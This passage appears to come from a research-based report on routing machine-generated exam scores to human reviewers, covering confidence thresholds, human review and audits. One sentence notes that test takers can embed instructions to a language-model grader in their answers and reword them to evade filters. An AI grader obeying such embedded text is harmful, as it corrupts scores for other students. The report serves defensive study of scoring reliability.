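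Routing requires right scores to have higher confidence than wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. A system that scores 75% of answers correctly and gives every score a confidence of 0.75 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence values give the operator no way to choose between answers. A common measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right score has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

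### Setting the threshold

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out the basic trade-off: a stricter system can make fewer errors among the answers it accepts, but it accepts fewer of them. An operator can see the trade-off by tabulating the marked answers at several thresholds. Suppose people have marked 1,000 answers, and the machine score was right on 800:

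| Threshold | Scores accepted | Coverage | Wrong scores accepted | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 200 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 80% | 112 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 60% | 54 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 350 | 35% | 14 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 150 | 15% | 2 | 1.3% |

An operator who can tolerate errors in 10% of accepted scores would choose 0.80, the lowest threshold in the table that meets the limit, or 0.90 if the limit were 5%. In the earlier budget for 10,000 answers, human work took about 177 hours at 60% coverage and about 256 hours at 35%. The stricter threshold therefore adds 79 hours of work and cuts the number of wrong scores released from about 540 to about 140. That is roughly 12 minutes of marking for each error avoided, provided that people mark the extra answers correctly.

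The 4% is only an estimate, because it comes from 14 errors in 350 answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the threshold using an upper confidence bound on the error rate. Here the standard 95% bound is about 6.2%, so a cautious operator with a 5% limit would have to raise the threshold to 0.95. With 4,000 marked answers and the same proportions, the bound at 0.90 would fall to just under 5%. Marking more answers at the start can therefore greatly reduce the marking needed later. The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

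*Beyond the Score* (2025) applies a related technique, conformal prediction, to essays. The software returns a set of possible scores, such as 3 and 4, built to contain the true score for at least 90% of future essays. An operator could accept the software's score only when the set contains a single score. But the 90% applies to all essays together, so the accepted scores could be wrong more than 10% of the time.

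An overall error rate of 4% can also hide a rate of 15% on one question and 2% on most others, or a much higher rate for students who are still learning English. The operator should therefore repeat the table for each question and each sizeable group of students, although the counts in these tables will quickly become small.

### How well confidence works for language-model graders

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven open models, ranging from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, on three collections of science answers. SciEntsBank and Beetle contain short answers, and RiceChem contains longer chemistry explanations. The models decided whether each answer met a criterion. The researchers compared token probability, stated confidence and agreement among five runs. They did not adjust any of these values afterwards.

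Stated confidence had the lowest average ECE, at 0.166, against 0.229 for agreement between runs and 0.235 for token probability. It also allowed the most automation. For the four larger models, the average coverage with no more than 10% error among accepted decisions was:

| Answers | Accuracy with no routing | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
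| SciEntsBank | 78% | 31% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Beetle | 73% | 17% | 1% | 0.1% |
| RiceChem | 74–75% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Even at the best of these figures, people would have to do more than two-thirds of the marking. With a 5% limit, the highest coverage any model reached was 19.5%.

Agreement between runs did badly because all five runs agreed on 89.5% of decisions across the study, and unanimity is the strictest threshold an operator can set. If more than 10% of the unanimous decisions are wrong, no threshold will meet the limit. Twenty runs would allow finer distinctions, but would not help with errors that the model repeats in every run.

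The study also shows that calibration can be a poor guide to which scores a person should check. GPT-OSS-120B had the best calibration on SciEntsBank, with an ECE of 0.081, yet its coverage at 10% error was about 20%, below the larger models' average of 31%. Token probability, the worst calibrated method overall, had a slightly better AUC than stated confidence for the larger models on two of the three collections. Temperature scaling or a similar correction might have removed much of token probability's disadvantage in ECE.

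Cong and colleagues did correct the confidence values, and their ranking of the methods differed from the other study's. They had one model, gpt-oss-20b, judge 4,562 SciEntsBank answers as correct or incorrect, and used a tenth of the answers to fit a curve from each kind of confidence to the observed accuracy. On the rest, agreement between runs had the lowest ECE of the three single methods, at 0.029, followed by stated confidence at 0.051 and token probability at 0.096. The rankings may differ because of the correction, the choice of model or the way the researchers varied the runs, so neither can be assumed to hold for a new exam. Although agreement had a low average error, its confidence and accuracy differed by 0.279 in its worst bin.

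Their best results came from a separate model that combined the three values with the length of the answer and a measure of ambiguity. To measure ambiguity, they grouped the human-marked answers by meaning and checked how mixed the marks were in each group. A new answer counted as ambiguous if it was close to a group that contained both right and wrong answers. Without routing, the machine marked 70.4% of answers correctly. When they set aside the 40% with the lowest combined confidence, it marked about 90% of the rest correctly.

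That is two to three times the coverage that the larger models in the other study typically reached on SciEntsBank at the same error rate. But the combined method used human-marked answers from the same pool as the answers it was tested on, which an exam board may not have. For a new exam, people would first have to mark a sample of its answers.

Operators who can only rerun a model don't seem to need elaborate measures of agreement between its runs. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, tested 14 measures with 14 models on 14 scoring tasks, using five runs for each answer. Some measures used only the scores, and others compared the written reasons for the scores by shared words, similarity of meaning or whether one reason implied another. Measures based on the scores alone were better at separating right scores from wrong ones, and entropy did best on average.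 The ranking of the measures varied more between tasks than between models or prompts, so the operator still has to test the chosen measure on each exam.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

Confidence values tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that 86% of their stated and token-based values were above 0.8, and fewer than 1% were below 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept almost everything. The values also mean different things for different models, as the worked example showed for a single answer at T = 1 and T = 2.

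*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an operator keeps the same threshold. The researchers used answers from 46 students to 130 questions in a programming course at the University of Amsterdam. Three small models, gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, scored each answer 20 times on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Up to four people marked the same answers, and the most common human score was the reference.

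On the first assignment, they found the best threshold for each of 56 set-ups, including some that pooled the three models' votes. Most lay between 0.6 and 0.85, and the median was 0.7. They then applied 0.7 to the other four assignments and replaced every score with lower agreement by a human one:

| Scorer | Estimated chance of a correct score after routing | Human marking time saved |
|---|---|---|
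| gpt-4.1-nano | 78% | 42–59% |
| gpt-5-nano | 87% | 40–80% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89% | 78–87% |
| Three models pooled | 93% | 26–58% |

The individual human graders were at 91% to 95%, so only the pooled models reached their level. For a single model, a cutoff of 0.7 was too lenient. The model often gave the same wrong score in nearly every run, so those answers never reached a person, and some of the time saved came from leaving errors uncorrected.

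An agreement threshold of 0.7 may work well for the pooled models because it sends an answer to a person whenever one of the three models consistently disagrees with the other two. For example, if two models always score an answer 0.5 and the third always scores it 0.75, the most common score gets two-thirds of the votes, which is just below 0.7. With four models, if one consistently disagreed with the rest, agreement would be 0.75 and the same threshold would accept the score.

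The problem persisted with a larger model. When Korthals and colleagues added gpt-5, its repeated scores were so consistent that routing saved 93% of the marking time, and 87% of course grades fell within the range spanned by the human and reference grades. Pooling gpt-5 with two weaker models raised that share to 96% but reduced the time saved to about 40%. The weaker models graded poorly, but their disagreement helped expose some of gpt-5's consistent mistakes.

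These results probably make routing look slightly better than it is. The replacement scores came from people who had marked without seeing the machine score, and whose marks had also determined the reference. The researchers also chose thresholds using F1, which weighs a missed error the same as an unnecessary check. That may suit a course where a lecturer can correct errors later. For a final exam, a limit on the error among accepted scores is a better criterion, because a wrong result is far worse for a student than two minutes of extra work is for an examiner.

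Sometimes the remedy is a better rubric. One of the course's original rubrics required a one-point deduction if the student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero, and 45% of machine scores for that question were wrong. After the researchers loosened the wording to accept any explanation that you can't divide by zero, 14% were wrong. If a large share of the routed answers come from one question, the operator should look at its rubric before hiring more reviewers.

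### Continuous Flow

Routing is older than language-model graders. Pearson, a large testing company, developed Continuous Flow, a system that combines human scoring with the company's trained engine, the Intelligent Essay Assessor. In *Practical Considerations for Implementing Automated Scoring of Writing for Large-Scale Use*, Foltz, who worked at Pearson, describes the system's "smart routing". Software predicts which machine scores are less likely to agree with human ones and obtains an additional human score for those essays.

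Pearson studied the system for three years on PARCC, a set of school tests shared by several US states, before using it in live scoring in 2016. Foltz concludes that it performed better than human scoring alone, although this is the developer's own assessment. Texas later used low-confidence routing in its state tests too.

Continuous Flow is one of the methods that predict disagreement directly. This is relatively easy with a trained engine, because the developer already has a large sample of human-scored essays and can see where the engine's scores differ from the human ones. A prompted language model has no such sample for a new question, so its users have to rely on stated confidence or repeated runs, or collect human scores. Foltz also describes comparing the engine's agreement with human scorers across groups of students for every essay question, a check that is just as useful for the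 routing rule.

### Wrong scores with high confidence

In the threshold table above, a threshold of 0.90 still leaves 14 wrong scores unchecked, or 7% of the machine's errors. At 0.80, the share is 27%. *Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) cites earlier work in which 22% of wrong scores had high confidence. Raising the threshold leaves fewer errors unchecked, but finding the rest takes a random audit.

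High-confidence errors tend to be systematic. A model is uncertain between two scores when an answer is borderline, but if it has misinterpreted the rubric, it will make the same mistake every time. Uma and colleagues built a grader for primary-school mathematics in Singapore in which one language model writes a rubric, two more passes mark the answer independently and another settles disagreements. A final step inspects this work and labels the mark as high or low confidence. The researchers traced 37% of the system's errors to rubrics that divided the marks wrongly. Both marking passes used the same rubric, so they could agree on a wrong mark. The step for settling disagreements could also miss an error when both passes started from the same mistaken premise.

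A high-confidence label can make an error harder to catch. In a trial with 14 teachers, those who looked at a wrong mark labelled high confidence corrected it 57% of the time when they saw a step-by-step explanation and 64% of the time when they saw a summary. For wrong marks labelled low confidence, the figures were 62% and 69%.

Different models are less likely to share a misreading, which is why pooling them helped in Amsterdam. But they can still share one. In OpRaise's test of university essays, the three models agreed far more closely with one another than with the examiners.

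### Answers that need a rule of their own

Some answers should go to a person, or receive a fixed score, regardless of the scoring system's confidence. The software has to apply these rules before it checks the confidence threshold, since an essay written to exploit the system may well get a high score with high confidence.

Blank answers are the easiest case. Korthals and colleagues gave them zero automatically. An operator who does the same needs to distinguish empty answers from failed uploads and files the software can't open, which a person should check.

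Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* that a test taker who gives an off-topic answer may not be cheating, but may have misunderstood the question or typed the answer in the wrong box. An automatic zero would be harsh for an answer in the wrong box, so a person should decide. A person should also check unusual answers, because they may be right. In earlier work on the Amsterdam course, gpt-4o had penalised correct but uncommon solutions. One way to find such answers is to measure how similar each new answer is to those people have already marked, and to send a person any that have no close match.

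Test takers try to manipulate automated scores in many ways, such as repeating passages, inserting keywords from the question or submitting fluent gibberish. If a language model does the scoring, they can also write instructions to it in their answers. Software can search for such instructions, but they are easy to reword.

Samant and colleagues built a detector for memorised templates in the Pearson Test of English, whose results affect people's visas, jobs and university places. A template is a ready-made essay with gaps for the topic, and many are available online. The detector breaks known templates and the wording of the question into short sections and looks for near matches in the essay. It then counts the remaining text, which the test taker seems to have written. A classifier trained on 213 human-labelled essays uses these counts to decide whether the essay relies heavily on a template.

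On 106 other essays, the detector flagged 32 of the 55 that people had labelled as heavily templated and none of the other 51. Pearson had set it to avoid false accusations, so it missed 42% of the cases. All 32 flags were correct, but with so few, several per cent of the detector's flags could still be wrong in wider use. Pearson has people check a sample of flagged essays when it sets the threshold. The human labels are uncertain too. In a separate exercise with 4,000 essays, two readers agreed on whether there was any templating only 77% of the time. Readers often give a template the benefit of the doubt until they have seen the same phrases several times.

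The detector's detection rate jumped after each new version, then declined over the following months as online advice changed and test takers switched to other templates. Pearson responded by searching for new templates and updating the list. A drop in flags can therefore mean that fewer people are cheating or that they are cheating differently, and the operator has to read recent essays to find out which.

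### Scores near a pass mark

Operators can also send a person the work of students whose totals fall close to a pass mark or grade boundary. This rule depends on the total rather than on the confidence in any one answer. Errors that look harmless in single answers can add up across an assignment. When Korthals and colleagues let the pooled models score alone, the typical student's assignment grade was at most 0.3 points outside the range of the human and reference grades on the Dutch ten-point scale, but one student's was 3.2 points too low.

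The width of the band should be based on the measured gap between machine and human totals near the boundary. If the machine's totals there are usually within four marks of the human ones, a band of four marks on either side will include most of the students whose result might change. The models in OpRaise's test gave weak essays several marks more than examiners did. A machine with that bias will lift some failing students above the pass mark, so the band should extend further above the pass mark than below it. Checking only the students who narrowly failed would miss those errors and could only raise results.

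This rule delays part of the marking, because the operator doesn't know who is near the boundary until every answer has a score. It can also require a lot of checking when many students score near the pass mark. Reviewers can limit the work by starting with the lowest-confidence scores and stopping once the remaining ones could not plausibly change the result.

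## Reviewing a score without copying the machine

Routing improves students' results only if reviewers correct the wrong scores that reach them and leave the right ones alone. The budgets and threshold tables above assume reviewers do both. In experiments with teachers, pathologists and paid online workers, people who saw a suggested answer before settling on their own missed many of its errors, and some also changed answers that were right.

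### Automation bias and anchoring

Suppose an answer deserves 8 out of 10 and the machine gave it 5. One reviewer trusts the software, skims the answer and confirms the 5. This is automation bias, since a proper check would have exposed the error. Another reviewer reads every line but raises the mark only to 7, because an 8 looks generous next to the 5 on the screen. This is anchoring, and it could also have happened if a colleague had suggested the 5.

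Researchers often measure anchoring by the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's own mark and the suggested one that the person ends up moving:

w = (final mark − own mark) / (suggested mark − own mark)

For the second reviewer, w is (7 − 8) / (5 − 8), or one third. The weight is 0 if the person ignored the suggestion and 1 if they adopted it. Earlier research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice.

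Splitting the difference between the reviewer's mark and the machine's is sensible if the two are about equally accurate and make different errors. But the reviewer's job is to catch the machine's errors, and a mark that depends partly on the machine's is a weaker check on the machine.

An experiment can detect anchoring by comparing people who saw a number with people who didn't. Detecting automation bias, or extra trust in machines, requires showing everyone the same number and changing only its stated source. Warning reviewers that software makes mistakes might reduce automation bias, but only hiding the number is sure to prevent anchoring on it.

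### When review reduces errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, use the term undercorrection for accepting a wrong suggestion and overcorrection for changing a right one. Whether review helps depends on how common each is and on how often the machine is wrong. If the machine errs at rate e, and reviewers fix a share d of the wrong scores and spoil a share f of the right ones, then:

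Error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

With d = 0.6 and f = 0.02, the results are:

| Machine's error rate | Errors that reviewers miss | Errors that reviewers add | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Review nearly halves the weakest machine's errors but adds to the best machine's. It helps only if reviewers fix more scores than they spoil, which means that the machine's error rate, e, must be greater than f / (d + f), where d is the share of wrong scores that reviewers fix and f is the share of right scores that they spoil. Here the break-even error rate is 3.2%, but it would be 6.3% if reviewers fixed only 30% of the errors. If reviewers were equally good at recognising right and wrong scores, review would help only if they were more accurate than the machine.

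The 0.6 for d is close to what teachers achieved in the Singapore trial by Uma and colleagues, but the 2% for f is an assumption.

These values greatly affect how much routing reduces errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with a threshold of 0.80, 600 machine scores stood, 54 of them wrong, and 400 answers went to people. The machine had scored 146 of those 400 wrongly. If people mark the 400 answers perfectly, 5.4% of all the scores will be wrong. If they instead review the machine scores with d = 0.6 and f = 0.02, they will miss about 58 errors and add about five, and 11.7% of all the scores will be wrong. But if the same reviewers checked the scores above the 0.95 threshold, they would raise the error rate among those scores from 1.3% to 2.5%.

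The formula treats d and f as fixed, but a reviewer who has gone an hour without finding an error may well look less closely. It also ignores partial corrections. If the correct score is 8, the machine gives 5 and the reviewer raises it to 7, the formula still counts the result as wrong, although the error has shrunk from three points to one.

### Greek teachers and a wrong mark of 5

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran the largest experiment on teachers, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece, with 20 years' experience on average. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave the mark they thought it deserved.

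The suggested mark was always wrong. The work had five elements, and a list told the teacher which were right. For some teachers four were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether the 5 seemed to come from a colleague or from an algorithmic grading system. They then measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair one, ignoring its direction:

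| Suggestion | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.300 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between teachers such as subject, county and experience. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label had no detectable effect, but the interval includes an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues did find a significant difference between the two directions when they analysed all the teachers together.

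Teachers seem to have anchored on the 5 under both labels. They could have worked out the fair mark by counting the correct elements, and keeping the 5 would have left them 3 points away from it. On average, they corrected about half of the error when the 5 was too harsh and a little over a third when it was too lenient. But no teachers marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. Some teachers may give a weak student 3 or 4 for work worth 2 regardless of the suggested mark.

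Harsh suggestions always came with good work and lenient ones with poor work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the error's direction from that of the work's quality. This limitation matters less to an operator because the language models in OpRaise's test also scored good work too harshly and poor work too leniently. If the Greek result carries over, reviewers will be slowest to correct the machine when it underrates good work.

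The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. The effect was close to zero among their counterparts. The intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, so they are a weak basis for choosing reviewers, but they do count against the assumption that people who are comfortable with technology will supervise it better. The teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, so general doubts about AI did not reliably prevent the effect.

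The researchers also asked teachers what they thought of whoever had suggested the mark. They estimate that the AI's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect on harsh marks and its perceived responsibility for about 47%. These can't be separate shares, since they add up to more than 100%. Teachers answered these questions after marking, so they may have been justifying marks they had already given. The article is also inconsistent on the main point. It reports that teachers rated human graders as more able in both scenarios, but explains the result by saying that the AI label raised perceived ability. The mediation analysis is therefore suggestive at most.

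The experiment's task was much easier than real marking. Teachers judged one short piece of work with the right and wrong elements already identified, and half of them finished the whole questionnaire in about seven minutes. An examiner with 200 scripts has to find the errors first. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people rely more on the machine or more on their own judgement. The experiment is good evidence that a label alone can change a mark, but it is a poor guide to how much marks would change in a live exam.

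### Online workers checking an AI's readings

Beck and colleagues studied a task in which people had to find the errors themselves. They paid 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. For each of ten tables, the worker saw a figure for a given year and category and decided whether it was right. The researchers wrote the suggested figures themselves to control the errors.

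The researchers varied three things at random. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one, while the rest only had to reject it. Half saw only correct suggestions for the first three tables, and the rest saw only wrong ones. Half were offered a bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

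Workers rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the correct figure. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Overall, they judged 68% of suggestions correctly, compared with 66% in the other group, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Neither the three wrong suggestions at the start nor the bonus had a clear effect on accuracy.

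The workers did better than if they had accepted every suggestion, which would have made them right on only three tables out of seven, or 43%. But people who are right two-thirds of the time, on good and bad suggestions alike, would make almost any usable scoring engine worse, because by the formula above they would help only if the machine was wrong more than a third of the time.

Workers caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke the definitions in the instructions. One suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting rule, and only 21% of workers left it alone. These last two cases are the most relevant to marking, where an engine that misapplies the rubric gives a score that looks reasonable unless the reviewer applies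 the rubric afresh.

About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Suspicion helped when more than half the suggestions were wrong, but it could easily do more harm than good with a machine that is wrong 3% of the time.

The workers were not experts and had no student to consider, and every table had a definite right answer. Their task was fairly similar to checking a short factual answer against a mark scheme, but not to judging an essay. Every worker also saw AI suggestions, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have done without any.

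### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

A medical study offers a closer parallel to marking out of 100. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The specialists first worked on their own, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images. The estimates came from a real AI, which was accurate on about half the images and far off on many of the others.

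Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the specialists' typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the specialist's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, so a specialist who first said 40% and then saw 20% would end up near 30%. The AI's estimate influenced specialists less when it was worse than their own, but it still had some effect.

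The researchers counted automation bias separately, using a threshold of 25% tumour cells that matters for a type of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a specialist whose first estimate was on the right side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. This 7% can't be used as the undercorrection rate in the formula because it is a share of all assisted estimates. The rate must be higher among the cases where the AI was wrong.

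In another 29 cases, the AI moved a specialist from the wrong side to the right one. So specialists who changed sides to agree with the AI were wrong more often than right, even though their estimates became more accurate on average. Machine help could likewise bring reviewers' marks closer to the reference scores on average while putting more students on the wrong side of a pass mark.

Time pressure raised the weight specialists gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. Specialists followed the AI across the threshold 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

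The round with the AI always came second, and nobody repeated the task without it. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, and some of the 38 reversals may have happened because people often judge the same image differently the second time. Estimating a percentage by eye also involves no rubric or chain of reasoning to follow. But the specialists were doing a familiar task, and they still gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own.

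### An examiner who saw the machine's marks afterwards

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 60 handwritten midterm papers, each marked out of 20. Students wrote in a mixture of Arabic and English, and one question asked for drawings. AlGhamdi, who teaches computer graphics at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, had already marked 35 of the papers without seeing any machine marks, and used 20 of these to measure agreement with Claude Code.

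On those 20 papers, the machine's totals were on average 1.13 marks higher than AlGhamdi's. AlGhamdi then put the two sets of marks side by side and re-examined the parts of answers where they differed by half a mark or more. There were 116 such differences among 440 marks. A log records 19 decisions:

| Decision | Number | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the human mark to match the machine's | 8 | Human marks up 4.0 |
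| Raised the human mark for another reason | 3 | Human marks up 1.5 |
| Overrode the machine's mark | 7 | Machine marks down 3.5 |
| Kept the human mark | 1 | None |

After these changes, the machine's totals were only 0.68 marks higher. The main results, including a correlation of 0.97 between human and machine totals, all use the revised marks. Averaged over the 20 papers, AlGhamdi's marks rose by about 0.28 and the machine's fell by about 0.18, so about 60% of the apparent improvement in agreement came from the rise in the human marks.

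It isn't clear how much of this was anchoring. In several cases AlGhamdi had given no marks for a brief or awkwardly worded answer, then decided that the machine's half mark was fair. Tired markers make mistakes like that, and a second look should correct them. But seeing a half mark on the screen can also make a vague answer seem better than it is. The machine marked more generously, and all 11 changes to the human marks were upwards. However, AlGhamdi overruled the machine nearly as often as agreeing with it and left about 100 disagreements alone, which someone simply copying the machine wouldn't do. A second examiner who marked the disputed answers without seeing either mark could have settled the question, but nobody else at the university taught the course.

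The comparison also missed errors common to both marks, because AlGhamdi looked again only where the two marks differed, except in one part of a drawing question.

The unrevised gap of 1.13 is the better estimate of how the machine compares with this examiner working alone. On the other 15 papers, where AlGhamdi changed nothing, Claude Code's totals were 1.18 marks higher in one run and 1.37 in another. Operators should keep the original blind marks, because measuring a machine against marks that people revised after seeing its output will make the agreement look better than it was.

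### Marking first, or never seeing the machine score

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers enter a mark before the software shows them the machine's. This records what the reviewer thought but doesn't stop the machine's mark from influencing a second decision. Every pathologist had already made an independent estimate, and the AI still had a weight of 0.44 in the final one. Those first estimates were at least two weeks old, though, and people may hold more firmly to a mark they entered a minute ago. It is safer to lock the first mark and have another person settle any large difference, as Estonia does with its two human markers. Either way, the reviewer has to mark the answer in full, so the operator saves little time.

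Neither these experiments nor the Newcastle workshop compared reviewers who marked first with reviewers who saw the machine score immediately.

Hiding the machine score from the reviewer altogether prevents both automation bias and anchoring, but the reviewer also loses any useful advice. The pathologists were more accurate on average with the AI than without it, and AlGhamdi concluded that eight of the original human marks had been too low. A third judge, who ideally sees neither mark, can recover some of that benefit by settling large disagreements.

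Reviewers may still guess something about a hidden score. If they know that only low-confidence answers reach them, they know the machine was unsure, and they may look for faults that aren't there. Mixing in some randomly chosen answers makes this less certain, and the operator needs people to mark such answers for the audit anyway.

Two registered trials should help show what teachers do with and without a machine's mark. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos planned to give about 1,500 teachers either no AI grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI grades would be right and others wrong, so the trial could measure both undercorrection and overcorrection. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali planned to have 3,000 teachers mark a real handwritten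 script. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. Neither registry entry lists results, but both date from before data collection was due to end, in January 2026 for the first trial and July 2026 for the second.

### Showing evidence or confidence

The software could show the reviewer the passages relevant to each criterion instead of a score, and let them decide the mark. That would remove the anchor but keep some of the help. None of these experiments tested this approach. The first registered trial comes closest, but its teachers see the grade as well as the reason for it.

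Explanations shown alongside a mark have a poor record so far. In the Singapore trial, teachers made fewer corrections when shown step-by-step explanations than when shown summaries, although with only 14 teachers the difference could be chance. The pathologists' screen also highlighted the cells the AI had detected, and Rosbach and colleagues suspect that such explanations made people trust the AI more.

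Evidence can also lead a reviewer to repeat the machine's mistake. Claude Code's most common error in AlGhamdi's log was giving credit for the right vocabulary without an explanation. One question asked how the grey values in an image control the look of a material, and the machine awarded marks to students who mentioned "smooth" and "rough" but never said what the values do. A tool that highlighted those words would draw the reviewer's attention to what the student got right rather than to the missing explanation. Listing the criteria for which the software found no evidence would be more useful.

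The explanations vary in quality too. AlGhamdi judged that Claude Code accurately explained why a student lost marks in 93% of cases overall, but in only three of 11 cases on the drawing question. Its marks also varied most between runs on that question, so the explanations were least accurate where a reviewer would most need help.

Showing reviewers the machine's confidence has been tested once, in a small study, again in Singapore. Reviewers made slightly fewer corrections to scores labelled high-confidence. If the pattern is real, such labels make reviewers less likely to correct the errors that routing is already most likely to miss. An operator can use confidence to choose which answers to send for review without showing it to reviewers.

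Reviewers' confidence isn't a dependable safeguard. The pathologists felt surer of their estimates with the AI than without it, and the surer they felt while using it, the more they relied on it. Asking reviewers to tick a box marked "certain" would therefore not reliably identify the scores they had checked properly.

### Effort, training and planted errors

Review software can also discourage corrections by making them more work. If reviewers can confirm a score with one click but have to write a paragraph to change it, they will probably miss more errors but wrongly change fewer correct scores, as did the online workers who had to enter the right figure. That may be acceptable if the machine is very accurate, but not if it is poor. To avoid this, an operator can ask for a short reason whether the reviewer confirms or changes the score. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide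 whether the suggestions are right and another supply the corrections. Their results give no reason to expect much from bonuses, although the one they tested was small and went only to the top tenth of workers.

None of these experiments compared trained reviewers with untrained ones. The online workers had a short tutorial with two worked examples, and most still missed the errors that broke the definitions. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but experience made no detectable difference among the Greek teachers. Goulas and colleagues reasonably recommend training teachers to audit AI marks, but their study did not test this. The most promising training material is probably the machine's own past errors, such as giving credit for keywords or reading a crossed-out answer as the student's choice, because reviewers who have seen these errors know what to look for.

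Operators can also plant scores they know to be wrong among the ordinary ones, partly to keep reviewers alert. In the closest test of this, the online workers who started with three wrong suggestions were no more accurate afterwards than the others, but nobody had told them that those suggestions were wrong. Planted errors might work better if reviewers learned which ones they had missed, and none of these experiments tried that.

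The other aim is to measure d and f, and planted scores can do this whether or not they change anyone's behaviour. The planted errors must resemble the machine's real ones. An operator who planted only obvious slips, like the mistyped digits that online workers caught 82% of the time, would greatly overestimate how many misapplied rubrics reviewers catch. The operator must also remove every planted score before results go out. Reviewers who fail to correct errors will do further damage if the model is later trained on their decisions.

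Measuring f takes more answers than measuring d. If reviewers fix 30 of 50 planted errors, d is probably between 46% and 72%. If they change four of 200 scores that were right, f could be between 0.8% and 5%. If d is 60%, the machine's break-even error rate is between about 1% and 8%, so an operator whose machine is wrong 5% of the time can't tell whether review is helping. With 1,000 right scores, of which reviewers changed 20, the break-even range narrows to between 2% and 5%. Somebody has to confirm that those 1,000 scores were right by marking the answers without seeing the machine score, which takes at least 33 hours at two minutes each.

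## Auditing accepted scores and detecting drift

The error rate among routed answers is a poor guide to the error rate among accepted ones. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.80, the machine wrongly scored 36.5% of the 400 routed answers but only 9% of the 600 accepted ones. The operator could not have inferred the second rate from the first, because the 400 routed answers were chosen for their low confidence. If a software update doubled the errors among accepted scores, reviewers could still find the same error rate among routed answers.

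The operator needs a blind, random audit sample to find out how many accepted scores are wrong. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) advises human rating of a sample even when a test reports only machine scores. It also advises testing programmes to plan when they will collect these ratings and how many they need.

The operator must also decide whether audit marks count towards students' results. If they do, students in the sample get more reliable scores than everyone else. If they don't, the operator ignores what it knows about those students' work. ETS leaves the choice to each programme, and in one of its case studies the extra ratings didn't count. Ignoring an audit mark is easier to defend when it differs from the automated score by one point on a matter of judgement than when the automated score is obviously wrong.

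A second language model would be a cheaper auditor than a person, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) found that all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the 761 essays from OpRaise's test. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 19%.

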